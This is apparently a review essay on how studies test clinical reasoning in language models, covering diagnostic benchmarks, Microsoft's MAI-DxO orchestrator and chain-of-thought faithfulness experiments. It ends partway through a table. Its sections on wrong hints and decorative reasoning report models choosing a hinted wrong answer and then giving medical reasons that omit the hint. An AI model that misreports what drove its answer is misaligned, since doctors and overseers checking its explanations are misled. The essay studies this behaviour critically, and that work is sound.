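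> A young woman has a severe one-sided headache and a fever. You are thinking of a brain abscess. You then learn that she had a tooth infection two weeks ago. How does this affect your hypothesis?

There is no single right answer. In the usual scoring method, a panel of experts takes the test first, and an answer's score is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If six of ten experts choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0, then +1 scores 1 point, +2 scores 0.5 and 0 scores about 0.17.

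PCMedProject's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* describes a benchmark of 750 such questions, which McCoy and colleagues built from ten international datasets, nine of them newly released. They presented it first in a preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, and then in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The models they tested, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, often did worse than senior residents, and AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes this to overconfidence. In *Study*, ICT&health's report on the research, McCoy concludes that advanced models give too much weight to trivial details and often fail to update when the patient's information changes. Some tuning methods meant to make the models more helpful increased their overconfidence.

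In terms of Bayes' rule, a model that gives weight to a trivial detail treats a likelihood ratio of about 1 as if it were much larger, and a model that fails to update treats a large ratio as if it were about 1. A low score can come from either error, or from getting the direction right but exaggerating the size. A model that answered +2 to the tooth infection would lose half a point even though it correctly counted the infection as evidence for an abscess. Scoring direction and size separately would make the results much more informative.

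The scoring also rewards agreement with doctors. A model that calculated every probability correctly would lose points wherever the panel shared a mistake, and the pneumonia case suggests that such mistakes can be large. A model that imitated doctors well should do well, so a low score doesn't show that a model merely imitates them. If anything, it suggests that the model fails to imitate them on this task, perhaps because doctors seldom write down how much a single finding changed their minds.

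### Twenty-one models on teaching cases

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, an online medical reference. The models ranged from Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each vignette asks first for a differential diagnosis, then about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. The models received more of the case as they progressed, and the earlier parts of the conversation remained in their context. Each model completed each vignette three times, for 16,254 responses in total.

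The models did worst on the differential diagnosis. Their failure rate, the share of questions they did not answer fully correctly, often exceeded 80% for differentials and was lowest for the final diagnosis, which they usually got right. Rao and colleagues argue that doctors keep several possibilities open and refine them, whereas models "collapse prematurely" onto a single answer.

That failure rate depends heavily on the scoring. The questions are select-all-that-apply, and a response got full credit only if it included every correct answer and no wrong ones. Suppose a differential question offers eight conditions and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently. It would get all eight right only 17% of the time (0.8⁸) and fail the other 83%. A final diagnosis usually means choosing one condition, which leaves far fewer chances for error.

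The rule also treats very different mistakes alike. A model fails if it leaves meningitis off the list, and it also fails if it lists everything in the answer key and adds one reasonable extra diagnosis. If premature collapse explains the failures, the lists should be too short. The failure rate can't show whether they were, so counting omissions and additions separately would test that explanation better. The experiment also doesn't show that doctors would do better, because no clinicians took the test.

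Rao and colleagues also report overall accuracies between 81% and 90%, which are hard to square with failing more than 80% of differentials. Their main score, PrIME-LLM, helps to explain the difference. It draws the accuracies on the five types of question as the corners of a pentagon and divides its area by that of a perfect pentagon. With accuracies a to e in order around the pentagon, this is:

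Score = (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) / 5

A model with 20% accuracy on differentials and 100% on everything else would score 0.68. The models built for reasoning averaged 0.76, which is higher than that. The others averaged 0.67, which would have required nearly perfect answers to every other type of question. So the accuracy figures almost certainly include partial credit, although Rao and colleagues describe only the all-or-nothing rule.

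Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where much of the team works, said in a press release that every model reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. That figure isn't in the paper's text, and it probably also reflects partial credit. Suppose each question has five options and one right answer, and a model chooses only the right answer in 60 of 100 cases but adds one wrong option in the other 40. It judges all five options correctly in the first group and four out of five in the second, so its accuracy with partial credit is 92%, while its failure rate is 40%. "More than 90%" may well be true with partial credit, but it shouldn't be read as the share of cases with a fully correct answer.

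The settings probably lowered some models' scores. The researchers left optional reasoning modes off because they wanted to assess the base models. They also turned off web search. Some models, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, always reason before they answer, but others that the paper classes as reasoning models were tested with their reasoning mode off. The results therefore describe default behaviour in 2025 more than the best these models could do. However, the vignettes are public, so the models may have seen them in training, which would raise their scores.

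### Letting the model choose what to ask

In Rao and colleagues' vignettes, the case writer decides which findings the model sees, whereas *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) lets the model decide. The Microsoft researchers turned 304 of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case conferences into interactive exercises. Each starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One describes a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat and bleeding around a tonsil and hasn't improved on antibiotics. The model can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

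A second language model, the gatekeeper (OpenAI's o4-mini), reads the full case and answers each request. It reveals only what a doctor could learn from that question or test, and it refuses vague requests. If the published case doesn't include a result, the gatekeeper invents one that fits the patient. The researchers added invented results after pilot tests, because participants could tell from the answer "not available" that they were on the wrong track.

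The gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, so the results it invents could contain hints. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses and flagged eight as potentially problematic, but judged that none revealed the diagnosis. A third model, o3, scored the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 was enough to count as correct, and it allows a missing detail if treatment would stay largely the same.

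The researchers estimated medical costs by counting each visit as $300 and pricing tests from a large US health system's 2023 list. Running the model cost about $0.15 per case.

Without any special help, o3 diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly at an average cost of $7,850. GPT-4o diagnosed 49.3% correctly at $2,745. The o3 result is evidence against the argument that doctors' notes teach models to justify diagnoses but not to search for them.

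The cost weakens this evidence somewhat. A model might also reach many diagnoses by ordering every common scan and blood test for every patient, with little ability to tell which result it needed. Nori and colleagues inspected some of the cases and concluded that plain o3 tended to order reasonable tests for its current list of diagnoses, without choosing those that would reduce its uncertainty most for the money. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The model settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431.

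To address this, they wrote a set of instructions called the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which has one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. The second chooses tests that distinguish between them, the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks for consistency. After a debate, the panel asks a question, orders a test or gives a diagnosis. In its first round with the hand-sanitiser patient, the panel considered poisons available in the hospital. It asked him about sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

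With o3, the panel was correct in 81.9% of cases at a cost of $4,735. A version with a budget reached 79.9% at about $2,400, and one that combined several panels reached 85.5% at $7,184. The panel's instructions tell the model to do roughly what Bayes' rule recommends, but the researchers scored only the diagnosis and the cost, not whether the model's probabilities changed by the right amount.

### What the physicians were allowed to use

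In the 2025 version, 21 generalist physicians from the US and UK attempted the 56 most recent cases and got 19.9% right, at an average cost of $2,963. They could not use search engines, language models or any other online medical information, because the answers were available online. Most were primary care doctors, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. The best physician got 41% right.

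A newer version appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026, and Microsoft announced it under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the physicians could use textbooks and the internet this time. Their accuracy was 36.1%, compared with 83.2% for MAI-DxO with GPT-5. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* also reports that the system reached 80.3% and the physicians 46.8% on 325 emergency department visits from a hospital database.

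If the two groups of physicians were similar, access to references raised their accuracy by about 16 points. That would suggest missing knowledge explained a good part of their low score in 2025, as one would expect from the research on content specificity. The test still compared generalists with a system that has very broad medical knowledge, and no specialists or hospital teams took part. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka doktorları geride bıraktı! Teşhis testinde yüzde 83 başarı* points out that everyone also worked from text, so neither side had to cope with a patient who forgot a detail or described a symptom badly.

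### How much the orchestration explains

GPT-5 alone accounts for about 43 points of the full system's 47-point lead over the physicians. With a short prompt, it correctly diagnosed 78.9% of the journal cases at about $8,400 per case, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. The orchestrator added about four points and saved about $3,000 per case.

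The orchestrator mattered more for other models. The figures for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, come from Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*.

| Model and cases | Short prompt | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, journal cases | 46.4% | nearly 69% |
| GPT-5, journal cases | 78.9% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.5, journal cases | 72% | almost 87% |
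| GPT-5.5, emergency cases | about 85% | about 85% |

Oddly, GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5 with the short prompt but better with the orchestrator. A lack of medical knowledge probably doesn't explain this, since the orchestrator contains no medical facts and GPT-5.5 did very well with it. GPT-5.5 may have stopped too soon or ordered too few tests when it wasn't instructed to keep several diagnoses in mind. Comparing the length and content of its work-ups with and without the orchestrator would help settle this. The orchestrator made almost no difference on the emergency cases, which Microsoft attributes to scores approaching the achievable maximum.

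The savings are harder to attribute to better reasoning. In the 2025 experiments, the short prompt told models to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, but did not mention cost, while MAI-DxO had a panel member whose job was to keep costs down. Some of the savings may therefore come from telling the model to consider cost. A fairer baseline would add a sentence about cost to the short prompt.

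### Why the two sets of results seem to disagree

Rao and colleagues conclude that models reason poorly early in a case, while the Microsoft researchers report that models work through harder cases better than doctors do. The two groups measured different things, which explains much of the conflict.

| | Rao and colleagues | Nori and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The case writer supplies it in fixed stages | The model asks for it |
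| Early differential | Scored against a complete answer key | Not scored |
| Final diagnosis | Must match the answer key exactly for full credit | May lack a minor detail |
| Model settings | Optional reasoning modes off | Short prompt or five-role panel |
| Physicians | None | 21 generalists |

Both studies found that recent models do well on the final diagnosis, the only task they share. They differ mainly over the early differential, which the Microsoft benchmark doesn't score. A model could start with a poor list of possible diagnoses, order a broad set of tests and use the results to correct the list. It would then fail Rao and colleagues' first question but still count as a success for Nori and colleagues.

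A poor early list of diagnoses is still a problem when a doctor has to act before the results arrive. If a model leaves meningitis off its list for the woman with the headache, a lumbar puncture may eventually reveal it, but she may have gone hours without antibiotics. The Microsoft benchmark would not penalize the model for that delay.

The scoring and the settings could each explain much of the remaining gap, and the published results don't separate them. Researchers could run the same models on the MSD vignettes with reasoning on and off, and score the differentials by how many important diagnoses they missed. If the lists still left out dangerous conditions with reasoning on, Rao and colleagues' concern would still apply. MAI-DxO keeps a ranked list after every finding, so researchers could compare those lists with specialists' lists at the same point, and check whether each finding moved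 the probabilities in the right direction and by a sensible amount.

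## Experiments that alter the written reasoning or the network's internal states

A model can reach the right diagnosis and write out reasoning that played no part in reaching it. Staged cases can't reveal this because they mostly score the model's conclusions. Researchers have to intervene by changing the question to see whether the written reasoning changes too, changing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, or changing the activity inside the network. On medical questions, most of these experiments found that the written reasoning had little effect on the answer, but some tested something narrower than the papers claim.

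### A trace about the wrong disease

In the largest medical experiment of this kind, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (August 2026), Xu, Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks: MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical part of MMLU. Eleven were open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including HuatuoGPT-o1 8B. The other three were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the 14 date from 2023 or 2024.

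One MedMCQA question asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness and offers acetazolamide, dexamethasone, digoxin and diltiazem. Llama 3.1 8B wrote that acetazolamide treats and prevents altitude sickness, and correctly chose it. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic", which is a different illness in which people who have lived at high altitude for years develop too many red blood cells. In its new trace, the model wrote that mountain sickness is "also known as acute mountain sickness", discussed how to treat the acute illness, and chose acetazolamide again.

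That answer is still defensible, because doctors have also tried acetazolamide for the chronic illness and the other options are no better. But the reasoning trace describes a disease that the question no longer mentions.

To measure how often this happens, Xu and colleagues used a program to change a patient's age or sex, negate a finding (for example, "reports" became "does not report") or replace a word such as "severe" with its opposite. They then checked whether the new trace mentioned the new detail and whether the answer changed. The table covers 10,615 edited questions.

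| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentioned the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Trace did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

These figures cover only the 11 open models, because the researchers hadn't stored the commercial models' traces. Nine of the 11 neither mentioned the edit nor changed their answers in 68% to 96% of cases. The share was lower for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces (51%) and for Meditron 7B (26%), mainly because these two often changed their answers without mentioning the edit.

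The program looked for particular words, so it could miss a trace that described a chronic illness as "a longer disease course". Xu and colleagues therefore had a language model judge whether each trace used the new information in any wording. The overall figure changed only slightly, from 72.9% to 74.3%, so word matching doesn't explain the result.

### Edits that a doctor might also ignore

Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and Xu and colleagues report that the original answer remained defensible in 98.5% of them. The model was therefore usually right to keep its answer, so the 72.9% isn't an error rate.

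Suppose someone changes the headache in the earlier vignette from "severe" to "mild". The woman still has a fever and still needs a scan. A good explanation might mention the fever but not the severity of the pain, yet in this experiment it would count as a trace that ignored the change. Xu and colleagues argue that a faithful trace should reflect the edit even when the answer shouldn't change. That seems too strict, since a faithful trace only has to report what influenced the answer.

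It would help to know how often the original traces mentioned the original details. If they mentioned the patient's age in 12% of cases and the new traces did so in 10%, the low rate would mostly reflect how briefly the models write. The mountain-sickness trace is stronger evidence of a problem than a trace that leaves the detail out, because it restates the old detail. A count of traces that did this would be much stronger evidence than the 72.9%.

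The 98.5% figure is also less reliable than it appears. Both clinicians said that the correct answer clearly hadn't changed for only 60.4% of the questions, and at least one of them found most of the others ambiguous. The sample also included questions to which the researchers had only added an irrelevant sentence, such as one about a cousin's trip abroad. One clinician considered just 36.5% of the edited questions fully valid. Automatically swapping "woman" and "man" will sometimes produce a pregnant man, which a sensible reader might treat as a typing error.

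The rates at which answers changed help to put these edits in context. The table shows three general-purpose models.

| Edit | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a sentence from the question | 41% | 33% | 34% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence to the question | 26% | 17% | 19% |
| Negate a finding in the question | 24% | 16% | 17% |
| Reverse a severity word in the question | 13% | 11% | 11% |
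| Cut the trace short | 26% | 11% | 17% |
| Delete one step of the trace | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Swap synonyms in the trace | 18% | 3% | 0% |

Deleting part of the question changed at least a third of the answers, so the models were using the question. But adding an irrelevant sentence about coffee or exercise changed slightly more answers than negating a finding did. The comparison is rough, because only about 10% of the questions contained a phrase that the program could negate. Still, it suggests that many of the changes came from unstable answers and had little to do with the edit's medical content.

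The clinicians reviewed 75 cases in which an edit had changed a model's answer, and both judged the new answer harmful in 10. In one of those, a model no longer classed a patient with signs of sepsis as urgent after the researchers changed a demographic detail.

### Damaging the trace

Xu and colleagues also edited the traces directly. They removed the final answer, altered the rest and had the model continue from there. Some edits cut the trace short, deleted a step or swapped two neighbouring steps. Others changed a number slightly or inserted a neutral remark, for example that the order of operations applies.

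Averaged over five kinds of damage, accuracy stayed at 85% for GPT-4o and 82% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the median change across all 14 models was about zero. OpenBioLLM 8B fell the most, by 4.1 points, and HuatuoGPT-o1 improved by 1.2 points.

However, the model could still see the question, so it could have worked out the answer again even if the original reasoning had been useful. The edits were also mild. Apart from the altered numbers, none of them put a false medical claim into the trace, and a remark about the order of operations is no reason to change a diagnosis.

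Accuracy can also stay steady while many answers change, because some become wrong and others become right. Cutting the trace short changed 26% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, yet its average accuracy across the five kinds of damage fell by only 0.7 points. Llama's changes were probably mostly instability, since harmless synonyms changed 18% of its answers. But synonyms changed none of Qwen2.5 14B's answers, while cutting the trace short changed 17%, so its answers depended on the trace to some extent.

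The third test avoids the problem of damaged text. Nine of the open models answered the questions with and without writing reasoning first. The median difference was 0.4 points in favour of answering directly, though Llama 3.1 8B did 12 points worse with reasoning. The small median difference fits Prystawski and colleagues' theory, because many exam questions ask about pairs of facts that often appear together in training text, such as a disease and its usual drug.

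Xu and colleagues call a trace "decorative" if it doesn't drive the answer, and note that such a trace need not be misleading. Together, the three tests make it plausible that traces are decorative when these mostly small models answer multiple-choice questions, but they don't establish this for long traces on difficult cases.

### Blanking out the quoted evidence

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, March 2026) tested the commercial models GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Its main finding was that only about 10% of the models' reasoning steps were causal, meaning that removing the step changed the answer.

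The prompts in the appendix show that the researchers did not remove any reasoning. They did the following:

1. The model answered the question in up to five steps. For each step it gave a reason and copied an exact phrase from the question to support it.
2. The researchers replaced one of those phrases in the question with the word "REDACTED".
3. The model answered the altered question from scratch, without seeing its earlier steps.

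This changes the question without editing the written reasoning, as does replacing the right option with "None of the other answers". It tests whether the model needed a particular piece of evidence, but it can't show whether the model's answer depended on the written reasoning.

Most of the phrases that the researchers blanked out weren't essential to the diagnosis. In the printed example, a baby boy has repeated bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair, and white blood cells with large bubbles full of microbes. He has Chediak–Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder. When the researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still said that he had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections. The hair and the blood cells alone would have been enough for most specialists. A doctor could therefore have kept the same diagnosis and still reasoned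 well.

Afolabi and colleagues also argue that redaction improved answers more often than it harmed them, and take this as a sign that the stated reasons were unfaithful. Their own figures suggest the opposite, because the models had far more right answers than wrong ones before redaction.

| Model | Right before redaction | Redactions that spoiled a right answer | Redactions that fixed a wrong answer | Net change per 100 questions |
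|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92 | 5% | 31% | −2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86 | 11% | 14% | −7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 | 9% | 22% | −5.6 |

For GPT-5, 5% of 92 is a loss of 4.6 and 31% of 8 is a gain of 2.5, so the 31% is based on only eight questions. The paper gives Claude's fall in accuracy as 1 point in the text but 8 points in a table. Based on the same calculation, the table is almost certainly right.

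### Following a wrong hint

The same team's second and more worrying main result is that the models usually chose a wrong option when a line added to the question named it as the correct answer. GPT-5 did so in 74% of cases, Claude Opus 4.1 in 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 85%. Accuracy fell from around 90% to between 13% and 26%.

Following the hint may be reasonable, since the prompt stated it as a fact, and a student whose examiner announced that the answer was B might write B too. The problem is that the models' explanations often omitted the hint. Claude mentioned it in 51% of its explanations, and GPT-5 and Gemini never did. They gave medical reasons for an answer they would usually have rejected without the hint. Acknowledging the hint didn't reduce its influence, as Claude followed the wrong hint in about 80% of cases whether it mentioned the hint or not.

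A program searched the explanations for phrases such as "based on the hint", so it may have missed less explicit mentions of the hint. The explanations were only two to four sentences long. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro normally reason in hidden text before they write a visible reply, and that text may have mentioned the hint, though this would make little difference to a doctor who sees only the reply.

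Medical records often contain hints about the diagnosis. If a referral letter for the woman with the headache says "known migraine", a model might adopt that diagnosis and then explain it by her age and the throbbing pain rather than by the letter. A doctor checking the explanation would find nothing wrong with any of its sentences.

Some other cues rarely mislead newer models. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 saw several worked examples whose answer was always in the same position. The models often picked that position for the next question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on some tasks. Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test on their three models, which wrongly chose the favoured position only 1–2% of the time.

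### Removing one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, edited the reasoning traces of large commercial models. They removed one sentence at a time, gave the model the question with the remaining sentences, and checked whether its answer changed. A trace's necessity is the share of its sentences whose removal changes the answer. If this happens for only one of five sentences, necessity is 20%. A trace's sufficiency is the share of its sentences that each lead the model to the original answer when given alone with the question.

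The tests, published in March 2026, covered 16 models and six tasks. These are some of the results on MedQA:

| Model | Accuracy | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.4% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.0% | 4.0% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.6% | 64.6% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 26.2% | 73.2% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most models' answers don't depend on the reasoning they write, but that models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, such as o4-mini, do use their written steps to reach an answer. The low figures for Claude and DeepSeek are believable, but the high figures probably aren't.

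Gemini 2.5 Pro got 89% of Afolabi and colleagues' MedQA questions right, so the 41.6% accuracy reported for it elsewhere looks like a failure to read its answers correctly. The study that produced the lower figure had already had one such failure, on a news-sorting task. Its program misread Claude's replies and gave it an accuracy of 27% and a necessity of 73%. After the researchers fixed the program, accuracy was 86% and necessity 3.5%. Gemini's and Nemotron's MedQA results also combine low accuracy with high necessity, as Claude's did before the fix.

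The o4-mini results have a similar problem. One task asks whether a film review is positive or negative. When given the review and a single sentence of its earlier reasoning, the model gave its original answer again only 1.6% of the time, whereas random guessing would match it 50% of the time. Perhaps o4-mini often returned no readable answer, which a program could count as a change. If so, its necessity of 88% on that task is weak evidence about its reasoning, and the 24.4% on MedQA may be too high as well. The perfect accuracy on MedQA is also odd, since GPT-5 scored 95.8% in a separate evaluation.

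The claim that training explains the behaviour has its own weaknesses. xAI had not told the researchers how it trained Grok 4's reasoning mode, so they classified it as lacking reinforcement learning because of how it behaved in the test. Grok 4 therefore can't count as evidence for the claim. They also counted two DeepSeek-R1 models as trained by reinforcement learning, but these were smaller models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to copy R1's traces. Han and colleagues found that faithfulness was, if anything, lower in models that developers had rewarded for right answers after fine-tuning.

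### More than one route to the answer

A sentence can be unnecessary because the model ignores it, or because another sentence supports the same answer. Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out the second explanation. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, removing one sentence can break at most one of them, so necessity should be at most 1/k. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% on film reviews, so they infer that it would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd.

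The inference is invalid because the bound gives only a maximum for k, the number of routes. If necessity is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1 divided by necessity, so a necessity of 0.1% allows up to 1,000 routes but doesn't require more than two.

Suppose the trace for the woman with the headache contains these two sentences:

> Her fever with a new, severe headache suggests an infection inside the skull. The scan shows a walled-off collection of fluid in the brain.

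If either sentence alone is enough for the model to answer "brain abscess", removing just one never changes the answer. Two such sentences are therefore enough to bring measured necessity to 0%, even though the model uses both. Removing both at once would be a better test, although the model could still find the same evidence in the question.

Barez and colleagues describe the same redundancy inside networks. A model may reach an answer by several internal routes, so if researchers block one, another can take over. They also warn that a trace with missing sentences may look unlike anything the model would write. The answer may then change because the text is strange, so a change doesn't prove that the missing sentence mattered.

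Asking a model to reason faithfully doesn't seem to help. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, the necessity of its steps on film reviews rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. When Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini that its answer had to follow from its written steps, the way it responded to their edits hardly changed.

### Putting a false finding in the trace

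Inserting a false finding into a model's written reasoning forces the model to choose between that reasoning and the rest of the evidence, whereas the model can fill in text that has been removed. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal and Mahanta, July 2026) used false findings to test two small open models that read medical images, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma 4B. Its main results come from about 500 yes-or-no questions per model about X-rays and other scans.

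The researchers changed one clinical detail in the model's written reasoning so that it implied a different answer. For example, if the model had written that the heart was enlarged, the edited version might say that its size was normal. They then gave the edited reasoning back to the model, either quoted as evidence in a new prompt or placed where the model's own reasoning would normally appear.

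| | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Answer followed the false detail, quoted as evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Answer followed the false detail, in place of the model's reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Answer changed after harmless rewording in the same place | 3.3% | 0.5% |

Both models usually followed a false detail inserted into their own reasoning, while harmless rewording had almost no effect. The written reasoning therefore affected the answers in this experiment, unlike in Xu and colleagues' results. The two findings are compatible, because a model may not need its written reasoning to reach an answer but may still follow that reasoning after someone falsifies it.

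Many of the edits nearly stated the answer, however. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged and the trace says it is normal, a model only has to copy the conclusion. The models most often followed edits about whether something was present, at rates of 86.0% for LLaVA-Med and 74.3% for MedGemma. When the edit swapped left and right, the rates were 17.2% and 47.4%, although these come from only 29 and 38 questions. The traces were also short, averaging 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma. GPT-4o-mini wrote the edits and decided which answer each one implied, and no clinician checked them.

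The effect also depends on how the trace is returned to the model. LLaVA-Med followed the false detail in 73.5% of cases when the false text replaced the model's own reasoning, but in only 16.0% when the prompt labelled the same text as the model's earlier finding. An experiment that quotes a trace back to a model may therefore badly underestimate how much the model relies on the trace while writing.

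A model's reliance on its written reasoning isn't always good. When Bhowal and Mahanta quoted the false details as evidence, MedGemma's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 47.6%, even though it still had the scan. A radiologist who sees an enlarged heart on the film should trust that over a note that says "normal heart".

### A diagnosis inside the network

All of these experiments study models from the outside, without examining their internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) broke down the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, which are patterns that tend to correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced which features influenced others on the way to an answer, then suppressed some of them to see whether the answer changed.

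In one medical example, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has pain under her right ribs, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. The model had to give one other symptom to ask about, and its answer was visual disturbances. Asking about vision makes sense because the findings suggest pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect vision.

The findings in the prompt activated features for pre-eclampsia inside the network, though neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned the condition. These features then activated features for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder or bile duct problem. Features for that kind of disorder had also been active before the suppression, but more weakly.

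This looks a good deal like an illness script. The findings activate a possible diagnosis, and the diagnosis determines what to ask next. Changing the internal diagnosis changed the question, which is much stronger evidence than a plausible explanation from the model would be. It is also direct evidence against the idea that a model without written steps can only connect the words of the question with the words of an answer.

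But this example covers only one patient with a textbook illness, and one small model that Anthropic has since replaced. It shows that the model used an intermediate diagnosis, but not that it gave each finding the right weight or would have dropped pre-eclampsia if a later result had counted against it. The researchers say their method gave them a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their examples as cases where the method worked, so the examples don't show how often the model reasons this way.

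### Other medical work inside the network

Most research on internal states uses arithmetic, simple facts or short puzzles, and there is little medical work. In probing, a common method, researchers train a simple classifier to read a piece of information, such as a diagnosis, from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but Barez and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation, and the model may never use the information to answer.

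In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan and colleagues (2025) found that information about a patient's gender was concentrated in the middle layers of the network. Altering it there changed the patients the model described for certain diseases and its predictions of conditions more common in one gender, such as depression. This is good evidence that an internal representation can influence a clinical judgement. But gender is a background fact about the patient, so the work doesn't show how a model chooses between migraine and an abscess.

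Basu and Chakraborty ran a small test of internal states on 50 MedQA questions for each of three open models. They measured how much each model attended to the trace when giving its final answer, then repeated the measurement with the trace's sentences shuffled. A large gap would suggest that the model was responding to the content and order of the reasoning. The gap was only 2 to 5 points, below the threshold of 7 that they chose after looking at the results. A DeepSeek-R1 model had a gap of 3 points on MedQA and 19 on film reviews. The small gaps on MedQA fit the low necessity on medical questions, but attention doesn't show whether the information a network draws on changed its answer.

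One pregnant patient, some predictions linked to gender and 50 exam questions are too little evidence to estimate how often medical models work through a diagnosis internally. Repeating the pre-eclampsia experiment on a hundred varied cases, including some in which a late finding rules out the obvious diagnosis, would be far more informative than another probe.

### Reasoning outside the trace

If deleting the trace leaves the answer unchanged, the model got the answer some other way. It might have memorised the exam question, or it might have made the kind of internal inference that Lindsey and colleagues found, which happens before the model writes a word. Editing the trace can't distinguish these explanations, so a model that doesn't use its trace may still have reasoned.

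A language model can calculate an answer and then give a wrong account of how it did so. Barez and colleagues describe an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Lindsey and colleagues found features that work like a lookup table, for adding something near 36 to something near 60, alongside features that calculate. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

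A medical model could likewise recognise an abscess from the fever and the scan, but write about the patient's age and throbbing pain in its reasoning. The problem would then be more with the written reasoning than with the diagnosis.

A trace that misrepresents the model's computation is still a serious failure for anyone who relies on it. Barez and colleagues classified 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, the main argument or method depended on the trace being a true account of how the model reached its answer. If a hospital checks a model's diagnoses by reading its reasons, and those reasons are invented, it will have trouble telling sound diagnoses from unsound ones.

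### Doctors' accounts of their own decisions

Doctors also misreport what influenced them. Evans and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies in the prescription of lipid lowering agents*, asked family doctors how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol drug to each of many imaginary patients. The researchers used these judgements to estimate which facts about the patients had affected each doctor's decisions, then compared them with the factors the doctors said they considered. The doctors often named factors that had no detectable effect.

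Psychologists have long known that people can misreport the reasons for their choices. *Telling more than we can know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason, and almost all denied its influence when asked. This is much like a model that follows a hint and then gives medical reasons for its choice.

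So an inaccurate explanation isn't enough to show that a model can't reason clinically, because the same standard would rule out many doctors. The family doctors' decisions in the prescribing experiment did depend on facts about the patients, but not on all the facts the doctors listed.

This comparison is only partly reassuring, because the doctors in that experiment mostly exaggerated how much they considered, whereas the models in Afolabi and colleagues' experiment dropped answers that were usually right because of a one-sentence wrong hint, and two of the three never mentioned its influence. No doctors took that test, so we don't know how they would have done. Giving them the same 100 questions with the same wrong hints, and asking them to explain each answer, would show how much of this behaviour is peculiar to models.

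## What an evaluation needs to tell reasoning from imitation

A model that answers "brain abscess" in the headache case might have matched the case to similar text that ended in that diagnosis. It might have weighed the findings inside the network and then written a trace that it didn't use. Or it might have worked out the answer in the trace. These explanations predict different results on five tests:

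| Test | Stored association | Reasoning inside the network, trace unused | Reasoning carried by the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
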